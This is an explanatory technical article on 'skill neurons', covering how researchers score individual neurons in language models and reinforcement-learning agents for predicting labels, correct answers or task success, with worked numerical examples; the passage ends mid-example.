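# Skill neurons in neural networks: neurons whose activation predicts task success, and how they are identified

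## What a neuron, an episode and task success are

A skill neuron is a single unit of a trained neural network whose activation, the number it outputs, predicts how well a task is going. For example, an agent (here, a neural network that controls a simulated robot arm) learned to open a drawer in the robot simulator Meta-World. One of its neurons had a high activation in successful cases and a low one in failed cases. Nobody designed that neuron to track success, but it came to do so as training adjusted all the network's units together.

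Such neurons matter for practical as well as scientific reasons. If the ability to open a drawer depends on a few neurons that engineers can find, engineers could protect those neurons while the agent learns something else, since agents that learn several tasks in a row tend to forget the earlier ones. They could perhaps also remove the other neurons to get a smaller network. But a neuron's activation can also track success without contributing to it, as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without moving the car, and protecting such a neuron would do little to preserve the skill.

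### Neurons and activations

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one output unit of a layer. In a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

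In a made-up example, a neuron has three inputs: how open the robot's gripper is (0.6), the height of the hand (0.2) and the position of the drawer handle along its track (0.7). The weights are −1, 0.5 and 2, and the bias is −0.3. The sum is −0.6 + 0.1 + 1.4 − 0.3 = 0.6, and since this is positive, the activation is also 0.6. If only the handle position changes, to 0.3, the sum falls to −0.6 + 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the activation is 0. If a larger handle position means a more open drawer, this neuron's activation will tend to be higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, simply because the neuron puts a heavy weight on one coordinate.

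Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each grid produces one output channel, a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image, and the whole channel counts as one neuron. Because a channel contains many numbers, getting a single activation per image requires condensing the map, for instance by averaging it.

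Language models are mostly transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector $x$. A transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, look for neurons in the feed-forward part, which holds two-thirds of a layer's parameters. It computes

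$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK^\top + b_1)\,V + b_2$$

where $f$ is the activation function, $K$ and $V$ are matrices of weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases. The inner part, $a = f(xK^\top + b_1)$, is a list with one entry per hidden unit, and the entry $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. It comes about exactly as in the drawer example: row $i$ of $K$ supplies the weights for the sum. Row $i$ of $V$ then determines what the neuron contributes to the layer's output, in proportion to $a_i$. Because the computation runs once per token, a neuron has twenty activations for a sentence of twenty tokens, and a researcher has to decide which of them to use.

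Wang and colleagues point out that some earlier papers use "neuron" for the number $a_i$ itself, and others for one dimension of the vector that represents a token. They tie the neuron to its weights because they want to know how skills are distributed over a model's parameters, which stay the same from one input to the next. Two papers on "important neurons" may have searched different parts of the network, so comparing them requires checking their definitions of the word.

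### Episodes, returns and success

The drawer agent learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the current state and takes an action, then the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms*, a technical paper from 2026, uses the standard formal definition of a policy as a probability distribution over actions, conditioned on the current state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

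Many algorithms instead maximise a discounted sum, in which the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps into the episode counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. Discounting affects what the agent learns to pursue. Here, "return" means the undiscounted sum unless stated otherwise.

Much of the work on agents uses two test beds. One is Meta-World (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, closing a window or hammering a screw. In every task, the agent receives 39 numbers at each step and outputs 4, three to move the hand and one to control the gripper.

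The other test bed is Atari. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into reinforcement-learning problems. By default, the agent receives the screen image and chooses among 18 joystick actions.

According to *Meta-World+*, an updated version of the benchmark (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the 39 Meta-World numbers are the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same 18 measurements from the previous step, and the coordinates of the goal, which some experiments blank out. The input therefore often contains both where the object is and where it should be. An agent given these numbers does not have to work out from a camera image whether the drawer is open, and a short calculation may be enough for a neuron to follow success.

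In Meta-World, an agent can collect a lot of reward without succeeding at its task. In the drawer task, for example, the reward formula given by Yu and colleagues has two parts, each worth at most 5 points per step. The first part is at its maximum when the handle is within 2 centimetres of its target, and the second when the hand is at the handle. Both fall off smoothly with distance, so that the agent gets some guidance from the start. An agent that keeps its hand at the handle of a shut drawer therefore collects more than 5 of the 10 possible points at every step. *To Retain or to Adapt?*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn tasks one after another, uses episodes of at most 500 steps. In 500 steps, this agent would approach or pass 2,500 points, about half the maximum, without opening the drawer, with the exact total depending on how quickly it reached the handle.

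For this reason, Yu and colleagues give each task its own yes-or-no test of success. The test is usually whether the object lies within a small distance of its goal, often around 5 centimetres. The limit is 2 centimetres for the button on a coffee machine and 12 for pushing an object with a stick, where the robot must also be holding the stick. The success rate is the share of episodes that pass. McLean and colleagues, for example, run 50 evaluation episodes per task when they test agents that learn many tasks at once. Because a success rate describes the agent as a whole, connecting a neuron with success requires the outcome of each episode and the neuron's activation in that episode.

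Meta-World has also had two sets of rewards. A step of the pick-and-place task could earn around 1,200 points in the older set and 10 in the newer one, so returns from the two versions are not comparable. Success rates have the same units in both, but anyone comparing agents still has to state which rewards they were trained on. McLean and colleagues trained the same algorithms with both and got quite different agents. One method, PaCo, reached a success rate of 26.2 per cent on a set of ten tasks with the old rewards and 73.6 per cent with the new.

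Atari has no built-in test of success. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score, and the episode ends when the game does (or after a time limit), so the return is in effect the final score. What counts as a good return depends on the game. In the results of Bellemare and colleagues, a human beginner averaged 620 points in Asterix and 6,087 in H.E.R.O., so a return of 600 is close to the beginner's average in Asterix but only about a tenth of it in H.E.R.O. A better return also doesn't always mean better play. In Tennis and two other games, the best policy they compared with their learning agents in effect refused to play and so never lost a point. Sorting Atari episodes into good and bad therefore requires choosing a threshold, such as the agent's own average return.

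### The actor and the critic

Many agents, including the drawer agent, have an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes in the state and outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic estimates the return still to come, either from the current state or from taking a given action in it. The true return is known only when the episode ends, so the critic's estimates help the agent learn faster by providing feedback at each step. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a 2020 survey, explains that training uses these estimates to determine the direction in which to change the actor's parameters.

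The actor and critic may be separate networks, or they may share most of their layers. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021), for instance, a single network has one output for the actor and another for the critic. When the networks are separate, researchers can search either one for skill neurons. Training pushes the critic to estimate future return, so we would expect at least some of its neurons to become more active when success is near. Finding a neuron that tracks success in the actor is somewhat more surprising because the actor outputs only actions, although its choice of action also depends on how far along the task is.

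### Two meanings of "skill neuron"

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "skill neuron" in 2022 for neurons in language models whose activations are highly predictive of the correct label of an input. They adapted the language model RoBERTa to each task by prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors and leaves the model itself unchanged. They found, for example, a neuron whose activation on those vectors tends to be much higher for sentences with positive sentiment than for sentences with negative sentiment. The later work on reinforcement learning uses the same term for neurons that predict whether the agent succeeds.

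Predicting the correct label is different from predicting whether the model is right. Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, and gets 45 of each right. Neuron A is active on exactly the positive reviews, so it predicts the correct label every time. But it doesn't help predict when the model is right, because the model makes five mistakes on the reviews where A is active and five on those where it is silent. Neuron B is active on exactly the 90 reviews that the model gets right, so it predicts the model's success perfectly. But it predicts the label no better than chance, since treating "active" as "positive" gives the correct answer for 45 of the positive reviews and 5 of the negative ones, or 50 out of 100. A is a skill neuron in the sense used for language models, and B is one in the sense used for agents.

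The settings also differ in whether the model can affect the outcome. A film review's label is fixed before the model processes it. Whether an agent opens the drawer depends on its actions over many steps, and those actions depend on its neurons. So the activation of a neuron in an agent may reflect earlier progress, contribute to later progress, or both.

Both uses concern which parts of a trained network matter for doing a task well, and how to identify them. One method is to record each neuron's activation over many cases and keep the neurons for which being above or below their usual level best matches the label or task success. Another is to find out which words, images or situations make a neuron active. A third is to silence a neuron or add noise to its activation and measure the effect on behaviour. The last is to study groups of neurons rather than single ones, or features that a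 separate learning procedure extracts from the activations of many neurons together.

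## Language models: neurons that predict the correct label

Researchers had found single neurons that predict a label before anyone wrote about skill neurons. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) studied a network with 4,096 units that had learned to generate reviews without labels showing which were favourable. One unit's activation at the end of a film review tended to fall into one range if the review was positive and another if it was negative. By fitting a threshold to this unit alone, they correctly classified 92.30 per cent of test reviews from the film website IMDB, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

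They noticed the unit while checking which units contributed most to their classifiers. In December 2022, Wang and colleagues published a systematic procedure for searching for such neurons.

### Prompt tuning

Wang and colleagues searched for skill neurons in RoBERTa, a 110-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words. To classify film reviews with such a model, a user has to turn the classification into a language task, for example by putting an instruction before the review. Google Research's *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts* gives the example "Is the following movie review positive or negative?" Good instructions take effort to write, and they often work less well than retraining the model. With written prompts, the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 scored 5 points lower on the language benchmark SuperGLUE than a retrained model with 800 times fewer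 parameters.

Prompt tuning replaces the written instruction with trained vectors. A language model converts every token into a vector before its first layer, so one can also insert vectors that don't correspond to any word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained a set of such vectors, called a soft prompt, by backpropagation, the usual training procedure for neural networks, while keeping the model's weights frozen. This worked as well as retraining all the weights in models with billions of parameters.

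Wang and colleagues put 127 of these vectors and a blank in front of each sentence, and RoBERTa had to fill the blank with a word such as "Positive" or "Negative". Training changed only the vectors $P = \{p_1, \ldots, p_{127}\}$, so as to maximise the probability

$$p(y \mid \text{blank}, P, x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

of the correct word $y$ for a sentence with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$.

The soft prompt also gives researchers fixed positions at which to compare a neuron's activations across inputs. Reviews differ in length and wording, but each comes with the same 127 prompt vectors. Since these vectors are identical for every input, a neuron's activation on one of them can differ between inputs only because the attention modules have moved information from the input to that position.

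### How the score works

Take a task with two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. For each neuron $\mathcal{N}$ and each prompt token $p_i$, the procedure first computes the baseline activation, which is the neuron's mean activation on that token over all sentences in the training set:

$$a_{\mathrm{bsl}}(\mathcal{N}, p_i) = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{train}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\mathrm{train}}} a(\mathcal{N}, p_i, x)$$

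Wang and colleagues then treat an activation above the baseline as a prediction of label 1, and any other activation as a prediction of label 0. They count how often these predictions are right on a validation set, a separate collection of labelled sentences:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p_i) = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{dev}}|} \sum_{(x, y) \in D_{\mathrm{dev}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[a(\mathcal{N}, p_i, x) > a_{\mathrm{bsl}}(\mathcal{N}, p_i)] = y\,\big]$$

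Here $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The inner indicator is the neuron's prediction, and the outer indicator is 1 when that prediction matches the label.

For example, suppose a neuron's baseline on some prompt token is 0.4 and the validation set has ten reviews. The neuron's activations are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on the five positive reviews, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 on the five negative ones. The activation is above the baseline on four positive reviews and below it on four negative ones, so the neuron's accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

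Another neuron might be above its baseline on only one of the positive reviews and on four of the negative ones. Its accuracy is 0.2, but someone who read it the other way round, with a high activation meaning "negative", would be right in 8 cases out of 10. It carries as much information about the label as the first neuron. The choice of which label to call 1 is arbitrary anyway, and swapping the two would turn the first neuron's 0.8 into 0.2 without changing anything in the network. Wang and colleagues therefore use the larger of the two numbers, which they call the neuron's predictivity:

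$$\mathrm{Pred}(\mathcal{N}, p_i) = \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p_i),\; 1 - \mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N}, p_i)\big)$$

The paper compares neurons with a negative correlation to inhibitory neurons, which also contribute to brain function. Under the scoring rule, no neuron can score below 0.5.

A neuron now has 127 scores, one per prompt token, and the procedure keeps the best. To find neurons that are consistently predictive, Wang and colleagues trained five soft prompts $P_1, \ldots, P_5$ from different random starting points, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the five best scores:

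$$\mathrm{Pred}(\mathcal{N}) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \max_{p_j \in P_k} \mathrm{Pred}(\mathcal{N}, p_j)$$

If a neuron's best scores in the five prompts are 0.80, 0.84, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.81, its final score is their average, 0.81. A high final score means that the neuron predicted the label well at some token in each prompt, but the token may differ between prompts. High activation may also go with positive reviews in one prompt and with negative reviews in another, because the formula takes the larger of the two accuracies before it averages.

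Finally, Wang and colleagues rank all neurons by their final scores. They set no fixed score above which a neuron counts as a skill neuron, and the number they take from the top of the list depends on the experiment.

The procedure uses the mean as its threshold, whereas Radford and colleagues fitted theirs to the labels. Using the mean is simple, but it can underrate a neuron whose activations are skewed. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0 on every negative review, 1 on 90% of positive reviews and 20 on the other 10%. A threshold of 0.5 would classify every review correctly. But if half the reviews are positive, the mean is 1.45, which is above the neuron's activation on most positive reviews, so the neuron scores only 0.55.

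Wang and colleagues tried two variants of the score on the film-review data set SST-2. One averaged over the prompt tokens instead of taking the best, and the other counted only positive correlations. Both gave much lower scores, which Wang and colleagues regard as underestimates. But the lower scores alone don't show that the variants are worse at picking out the neurons that matter, because a maximum can never be smaller than the average or than one of its two parts.

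They also considered disturbing each neuron in turn to see how the model's answers change, which would measure a neuron's importance more directly. But this requires a separate run for every neuron, which was more computation than they had available, while a single run over the data records every neuron's activations. They therefore disturbed neurons only afterwards, many at once, to check that the model depends on the top-ranked ones.

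### Tasks with more than two labels

Checking whether a neuron's activation is above or below the baseline can only distinguish two labels, so Wang and colleagues split tasks with three labels into two binary subtasks. In their tweet data set, where a tweet can be positive, negative or neutral, one subtask is to tell positive tweets from negative ones, and the other is to tell neutral tweets from the rest. They did the same with MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither.

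Wang and colleagues rank neurons separately for each subtask, but use soft prompts from the original three-way task. They take an equal number of top neurons from each ranking as the skill neurons for the whole task, so a list of 100 for MNLI contains the top 50 for each subtask. To predict one of the three labels, they give the activations of the top neuron from each of the two subtasks to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each label. On MNLI, a plot of these two activations shows a distinguishable cluster for each label.

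Wang and colleagues reduced the two topic data sets to two topics each instead of splitting them. They kept only business and sports news from AG News, which has 4 topics, and only companies and athletes from DBpedia, which has 14.

### How well the top neurons predict

The table below gives the accuracies Wang and colleagues obtained, averaged over five soft prompts. The last column shows the accuracy of the single best neuron for binary tasks and of the logistic regression on two neurons for three-way tasks.

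| Data set | What the labels distinguish | RoBERTa with prompt tuning (%) | Top neuron or neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | positive or negative film review | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Tweets | positive, negative or neutral tweet | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | implication, contradiction or neither | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 85.7 | 86.0 |
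| AG News | business or sports | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | company or athlete | 99.7 | 99.8 |

In all five binary tasks, one neuron does about as well as the whole model. In four of them it scores higher, by at most 0.4 percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the neuron because Wang and colleagues report its score on the same validation examples they used to select it.

The tweets are the exception. Accuracy on them is 56 per cent, well above the one third expected from guessing but 14 points below the full model. Wang and colleagues describe the top neurons as comparable to prompt tuning for all seven tasks, which is generous in this case. Splitting a three-way task into two doesn't seem to be the problem in itself, since doing so on MNLI lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Perhaps the model's classification of tweets depends on more neurons.

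A neuron that predicts the label as accurately as the whole model could sit late in the network and only reflect a result that earlier neurons have computed. Consistent with this, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, found the most predictive neurons mostly in the upper layers, nearer the output. They repeated the search with RoBERTa on a partly different set of binary tasks, including paraphrase detection and ethical judgments, and extended it to T5, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. In RoBERTa, the best neurons again roughly matched the model's accuracy. In T5, where the method could cover only the encoder, they matched it or fell slightly short.

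Ackermann and Ohmer also tested both models on adversarial examples, which are sentences with typos, replaced words or other small changes that mislead a model but preserve the meaning. RoBERTa's accuracy dropped from 98.7 to 45.3 per cent on film reviews and from 87.1 to 37.2 per cent on pairs of questions that may be paraphrases. Almost all neurons scored higher than the model. For many of them this means little, because the score is the larger of two accuracies and can't go below 50 per cent. But the most predictive neurons also beat the model before Ackermann and Ohmer took the larger accuracy, so some of RoBERTa's neurons predicted the correct label more accurately than the model itself did. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that the model may not rely on these neurons when it makes a prediction.

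### Reading the prompt or reading the sentence

Earlier methods measured a neuron's activation on the words of the sentence itself. For example, *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) took a unit's highest activation on any token of a sentence and measured how well it separated sentences about a given concept from other sentences. Other methods used the average activation over all tokens.

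Wang and colleagues compared their method on IMDB with using the maximum or average activation. Neither alternative found more than a few highly predictive neurons, whereas using activations on the soft prompt found a substantial number in every trial. They conclude that prompt tuning is crucial for finding skill neurons, but leave the explanation to later work. They also suspect that there are other ways to find them, since even untrained prompts gave fairly predictive neurons.

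Some of the difference may come from how the maximum and the average treat long texts. A film review can be mostly plot summary, with the verdict in one sentence. An average dilutes that sentence, and a maximum may pick up a single striking word from the plot. At a prompt token, the attention modules have already gathered information from the whole review, and training has shaped the prompt to make that information useful for the task. The comparison also slightly favours the prompt, because each neuron has 127 scores there, from which the best is taken, and only one with a maximum or an average. With 5,000 validation reviews, though, chance alone could not raise a neuron's score from 50 per cent to around 90.

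### Replacing the label with another measure

Sentiment labels exist only because people have sorted the reviews, and many abilities of language models don't come with a list of right answers of this kind. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, extended the method to such cases. (Three of them had also worked on the 2022 paper.) Instead of a label, they use a metric, which can be any number that one can compute for each example from the input and the model's output. For each neuron and each prompt token, they compute the Pearson correlation between activation and metric:

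$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} (a_j - \bar{a})(m_j - \bar{m})}{\sqrt{\sum_{j} (a_j - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j} (m_j - \bar{m})^2}}$$

Here $a_j$ and $m_j$ are the activation and metric for example $j$, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{m}$ are their means over the validation set. The correlation is 1 if the metric rises in a straight line with activation, −1 if it falls in a straight line, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. A neuron's score is its highest correlation over the prompt tokens, and the method keeps the neurons with the largest absolute scores. Taken literally, this rule would miss a neuron with a correlation of −0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, which the 2022 score would catch.

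Zhao and colleagues call their method a strict generalisation of the older one, because a metric can also be a label with the values 0 and 1. The two measures can still rank neurons differently, because the older score depends only on which side of the baseline an activation falls, while the correlation also depends on how far away it is. For a neuron that is on for half of the examples and off for the other half, with equally common labels, a correlation of $r$ corresponds to an accuracy of $(1 + r)/2$, so a correlation of 0.8 means that the neuron's activation predicts the correct label 90 per cent of the time.

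The experiments used Qwen 1.5, with 1.8 billion parameters, and a soft prompt of 20 vectors. In Qwen, unlike in RoBERTa, a token can receive information only from the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the soft prompt between the question and the answer, so a neuron's activation on the prompt depends on the question but not on the answer.

In the first of their three experiments, they started from Skill-Mix, a framework for prompting language models to write text that requires particular skills. They had GPT-4 write question-answer pairs involving either spatial reasoning or creating a metaphor. The metric was 1 for spatial reasoning and 0 for metaphor. A small group of neurons had clearly different activations for the two kinds of pair, and ten had correlations with the metric of about 0.83 or more.

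This metric records which skill a question requires, not whether the skill was used well. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a ball is to the right of a box, the box is on a table, and the answer given is that the ball is to the right of the table. That doesn't follow, since the ball may well be on the table too, but the question and answer still count as spatial reasoning. A neuron could also correlate highly with this metric by responding to words such as "left", "right" and "where".

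The second experiment used HANS, a data set built to test whether models rely on shortcuts when judging if one sentence implies another. One shortcut, lexical overlap, is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. It fails when, for example, the first sentence is "The judge thanked the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer thanked the judge". The metric was whether an example was designed around lexical overlap. The best neuron's activations differed visibly across all three shortcuts in the data set, even though the search had not distinguished between the other two. The correlations were much weaker than in the first experiment, with ten neurons at about 0.43 or above. As with Skill-Mix, the metric describes the type of example, not whether the model relied on the shortcut.

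The third experiment used multiple-choice arithmetic questions from the benchmark collection BigBench, and no labels. The metric was the model's loss on each question, which is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of the correct answer, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer less probability. For a single-token answer, it is about 0.11 at probability 0.9 and about 1.61 at probability 0.2.

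Zhao and colleagues took a neuron whose activation correlated strongly with the loss and looked at the ten questions on which it was least active. All ten were multiplications that could be answered from the last digit alone. One asked for 56,510 times 52,373. The product must end in 0 because 0 times 3 is 0, and 2,959,598,230 is the only printed answer choice that does. Zhao and colleagues then sorted the questions by whether this shortcut was available and found clearly different activations in the two groups.

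Zhao and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown, and their method led to it without anyone suspecting it first. It is less clear that the model uses the shortcut. The neuron's activation distinguishes questions where the last digit is enough to identify the answer, but a further test would be questions where several choices end in the right digit. If the model relies on the last digit, it should do much worse on those. They claim only a correlation between activations and behaviour, and leave causation to future work.

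### From the correct label to the correct answer

The label of a film review is the same for every model, but the loss depends on how well the model handles the review. In the earlier example of a model that gets 90 of 100 reviews right, neuron A was active on exactly the positive reviews and neuron B on exactly those 90. If the loss is low on the 90 and high on the other ten, B has a strong negative correlation with the loss. A has almost no correlation with it, as long as the positive and negative reviews are equally hard for the model. Searching with the loss would therefore find B, while searching with the labels would find A.

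The loss is still an imperfect measure of success. If a model gives the correct choice a probability of 40 per cent, its loss is the same whether the strongest alternative has 30 per cent, so that the model answers correctly, or 60 per cent, so that it answers incorrectly. Since Zhao and colleagues measure the activation before the answer begins, a neuron can also correlate with the loss just because its activation reflects how easy the question is. This seems to be true of the arithmetic neuron, whose activation depends on whether the question has a shortcut.

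Other researchers have since used right and wrong answers directly. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six language models answer trivia questions and sorted the answers into correct ones and hallucinations, which are plausible but false. They then fitted a logistic regression to the contributions of all feed-forward neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights. In Mistral-7B, these were 0.035 per cent of all neurons. A classifier based on them recognised hallucinations with 78.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.7 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also did better on biomedical questions, but not in every setting. For Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, their accuracy was 43.1 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent for random neurons.

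Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, returned to scoring neurons one at a time. They tested four models on medical questions and read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. They scored each neuron by the larger of its AUC and one minus its AUC, where the AUC is the probability that a random hallucinated case has a higher activation than a random correct one. Like Wang and colleagues' score, this counts negative correlations as well as positive ones, but it needs no baseline, so skewed activations don't distort it.

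Classifiers built on the top-scoring neurons outperformed those built on random neurons mainly when both used fewer than about 50. With around 300 neurons, random groups did equally well, so information about whether the answer would be correct was spread widely across the layer. A top-ranked neuron may be one of a great many that carry much the same signal.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result using the method of Gao and colleagues. Eight of the 348,160 neurons in the model Gemma 3 4B were enough to detect hallucinations on biomedical questions with an AUC of 0.974. But across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one unselected neuron. When neurons are so closely related, a penalty of this kind tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily.

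## Reinforcement learning: neurons that predict task success

A reinforcement learning (RL) agent has no list of correct labels, so researchers can instead compare its neurons' activations with how well its attempts at a task go. Lan and colleagues proposed such a method in an April 2025 preprint and call the neurons it selects RL skill neurons.

An agent that learns several tasks in a row has to keep its old skills (stability) while staying able to learn new ones (plasticity). Lan and colleagues argue that existing methods mostly manage this trade-off for the network as a whole. They wanted to treat each neuron according to its relevance to the agent's existing skills, so they needed a way to find the relevant neurons.

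### Why start from the goal

Lan and colleagues call their method goal-oriented. They think researchers should study how an agent's neurons relate to its goal, by comparing each neuron's activations when the agent performs better and when it performs worse.

Scoring neurons by how well they predict success has some advantages over looking at how active they are or what they respond to. A neuron that is highly active at every step of every attempt can't be used to tell which attempts are going well. Knowing that a neuron responds to a closed gripper isn't enough to tell whether it predicts success either, since a closed gripper may help with one task and make no difference to another. Using success as the measure allows all neurons to be compared, whatever they respond to, and nobody has to guess beforehand which concepts the agent might use. As with language models, a single run is enough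 to score every neuron.

According to Lan and colleagues, earlier neuron-level work on agents mostly selected a part of the network for each task. A selected part can contain many neurons that contribute little, whereas scoring each neuron lets researchers rank them.

### The scoring rule

The method needs a measure of how well the agent is doing at each time step. Lan and colleagues call this the Goal Proximity Metric, written here as $q(t)$. In Meta-World it is success or failure, and in Atari it is the episode's return.

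The algorithm goes through an evaluation run of $T$ steps twice. In the first pass, it computes the mean activation of each neuron $\mathcal{N}$ and the mean of the metric:

$$\bar{a}(\mathcal{N}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a(\mathcal{N}, t), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} q(t)$$

Lan and colleagues call these two means the standard activation and the standard metric. The standard activation has the same role as the baseline activation in the method for language models.

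In the second pass, the algorithm checks at each step whether the neuron's activation is above its mean and whether the metric is above its own mean. The neuron's accuracy is the share of steps on which the two answers agree:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N}) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathbf{1}\big[a(\mathcal{N}, t) > \bar{a}(\mathcal{N})\big] = \mathbf{1}\big[q(t) > \bar{q}\big]\,\Big]$$

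The final score is

$$\mathrm{Score}(\mathcal{N}) = \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N}),\; 1 - \mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N})\big)$$

For example, suppose an evaluation run has ten steps and one neuron has the activations in the table below. The activations add up to 5, so their mean is 0.5. The agent succeeds on five of the ten steps, so the mean of the metric is also 0.5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
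|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Above its mean? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The neuron's activation does not match the outcome at step 8, where it is high although the agent is failing, or at step 10, where it is low although the agent is succeeding. The accuracy is therefore 8 out of 10, and since 0.8 is larger than 0.2, the score is 0.8.

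A neuron with the opposite pattern might have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. Its mean is also 0.5, but it agrees with the outcome only at steps 8 and 10, so its accuracy is 0.2 and its score is again 0.8.

The method keeps this second neuron because, as in language models, a low activation can predict success as well as a high one. The next layer can also use this neuron by multiplying its activation by a negative weight.

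As in language models, a single very large activation can lower the score by raising the mean. If the first neuron's activation at step 1 were 1.9 instead of 0.9, its mean would rise to 0.6. The activation of 0.6 at step 6 would then no longer be above the mean, and the score would fall to 0.7.

### How many neurons the method selects

Once every neuron has a score, the algorithm ranks all of them except those in the last layer, whose units are the network's outputs.

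Lan and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the actor for varied actions as well as for a high return. It uses one actor and two critics. In Meta-World, each network has three hidden layers of 768 units, which gives 2,304 neurons to rank. The Atari networks each have three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 channels, followed by two hidden layers of 768 units, for a total of 1,696 neurons.

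The top fifth of neurons in the ranking are the RL skill neurons. If the share is applied to each network separately, that is about 460 neurons in a Meta-World network and 340 in an Atari network. Lan and colleagues chose a fifth after testing different shares on one pair of Meta-World tasks (pressing a button from above and opening a window) to see which best helped the agent keep old skills while learning new ones. They think a smaller share misses some of the neurons that carry the skill, while a larger one includes unrelated neurons.

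The researchers list a limitation of their method: someone has to set the share of neurons that count as skill neurons by hand and adjust it to the complexity of the task. Every network has a top fifth, even one that has learned nothing, so finding RL skill neurons in an agent doesn't show that it has learned anything. The label means only that a neuron ranks in the top fifth, and the neuron in 450th place might have a much lower score than the one in first.

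### Success at a step or in an episode

In Meta-World, the metric is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a run contains both, the mean is between 0 and 1, so "above the mean" is equivalent to "success". An agent that collects reward by keeping its hand at the handle of a shut drawer therefore counts as failing at every step.

Lan and colleagues leave it unclear whether they mark success per step or per episode, and the Meta-World software allows both. According to *Evaluation*, a page of the Farama Foundation's Meta-World documentation, every environment provides a success flag, which is 0 until the agent has accomplished the task and 1 once it has. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this flag as a reward at each step. A researcher could likewise use the flag at step $t$ as $q(t)$, or give every step of an episode the same value according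 to whether the episode was a success.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two neurons. Suppose an agent makes two attempts to open a drawer, each lasting 500 steps. In the first attempt, the drawer is shut for the first 400 steps and open for the last 100. In the second, it never opens. Neuron C's activation is 1 whenever the drawer is open and 0 whenever it is shut. Neuron D's activation is 1 throughout the first attempt and 0 throughout the second, perhaps because it responds to where the drawer is.

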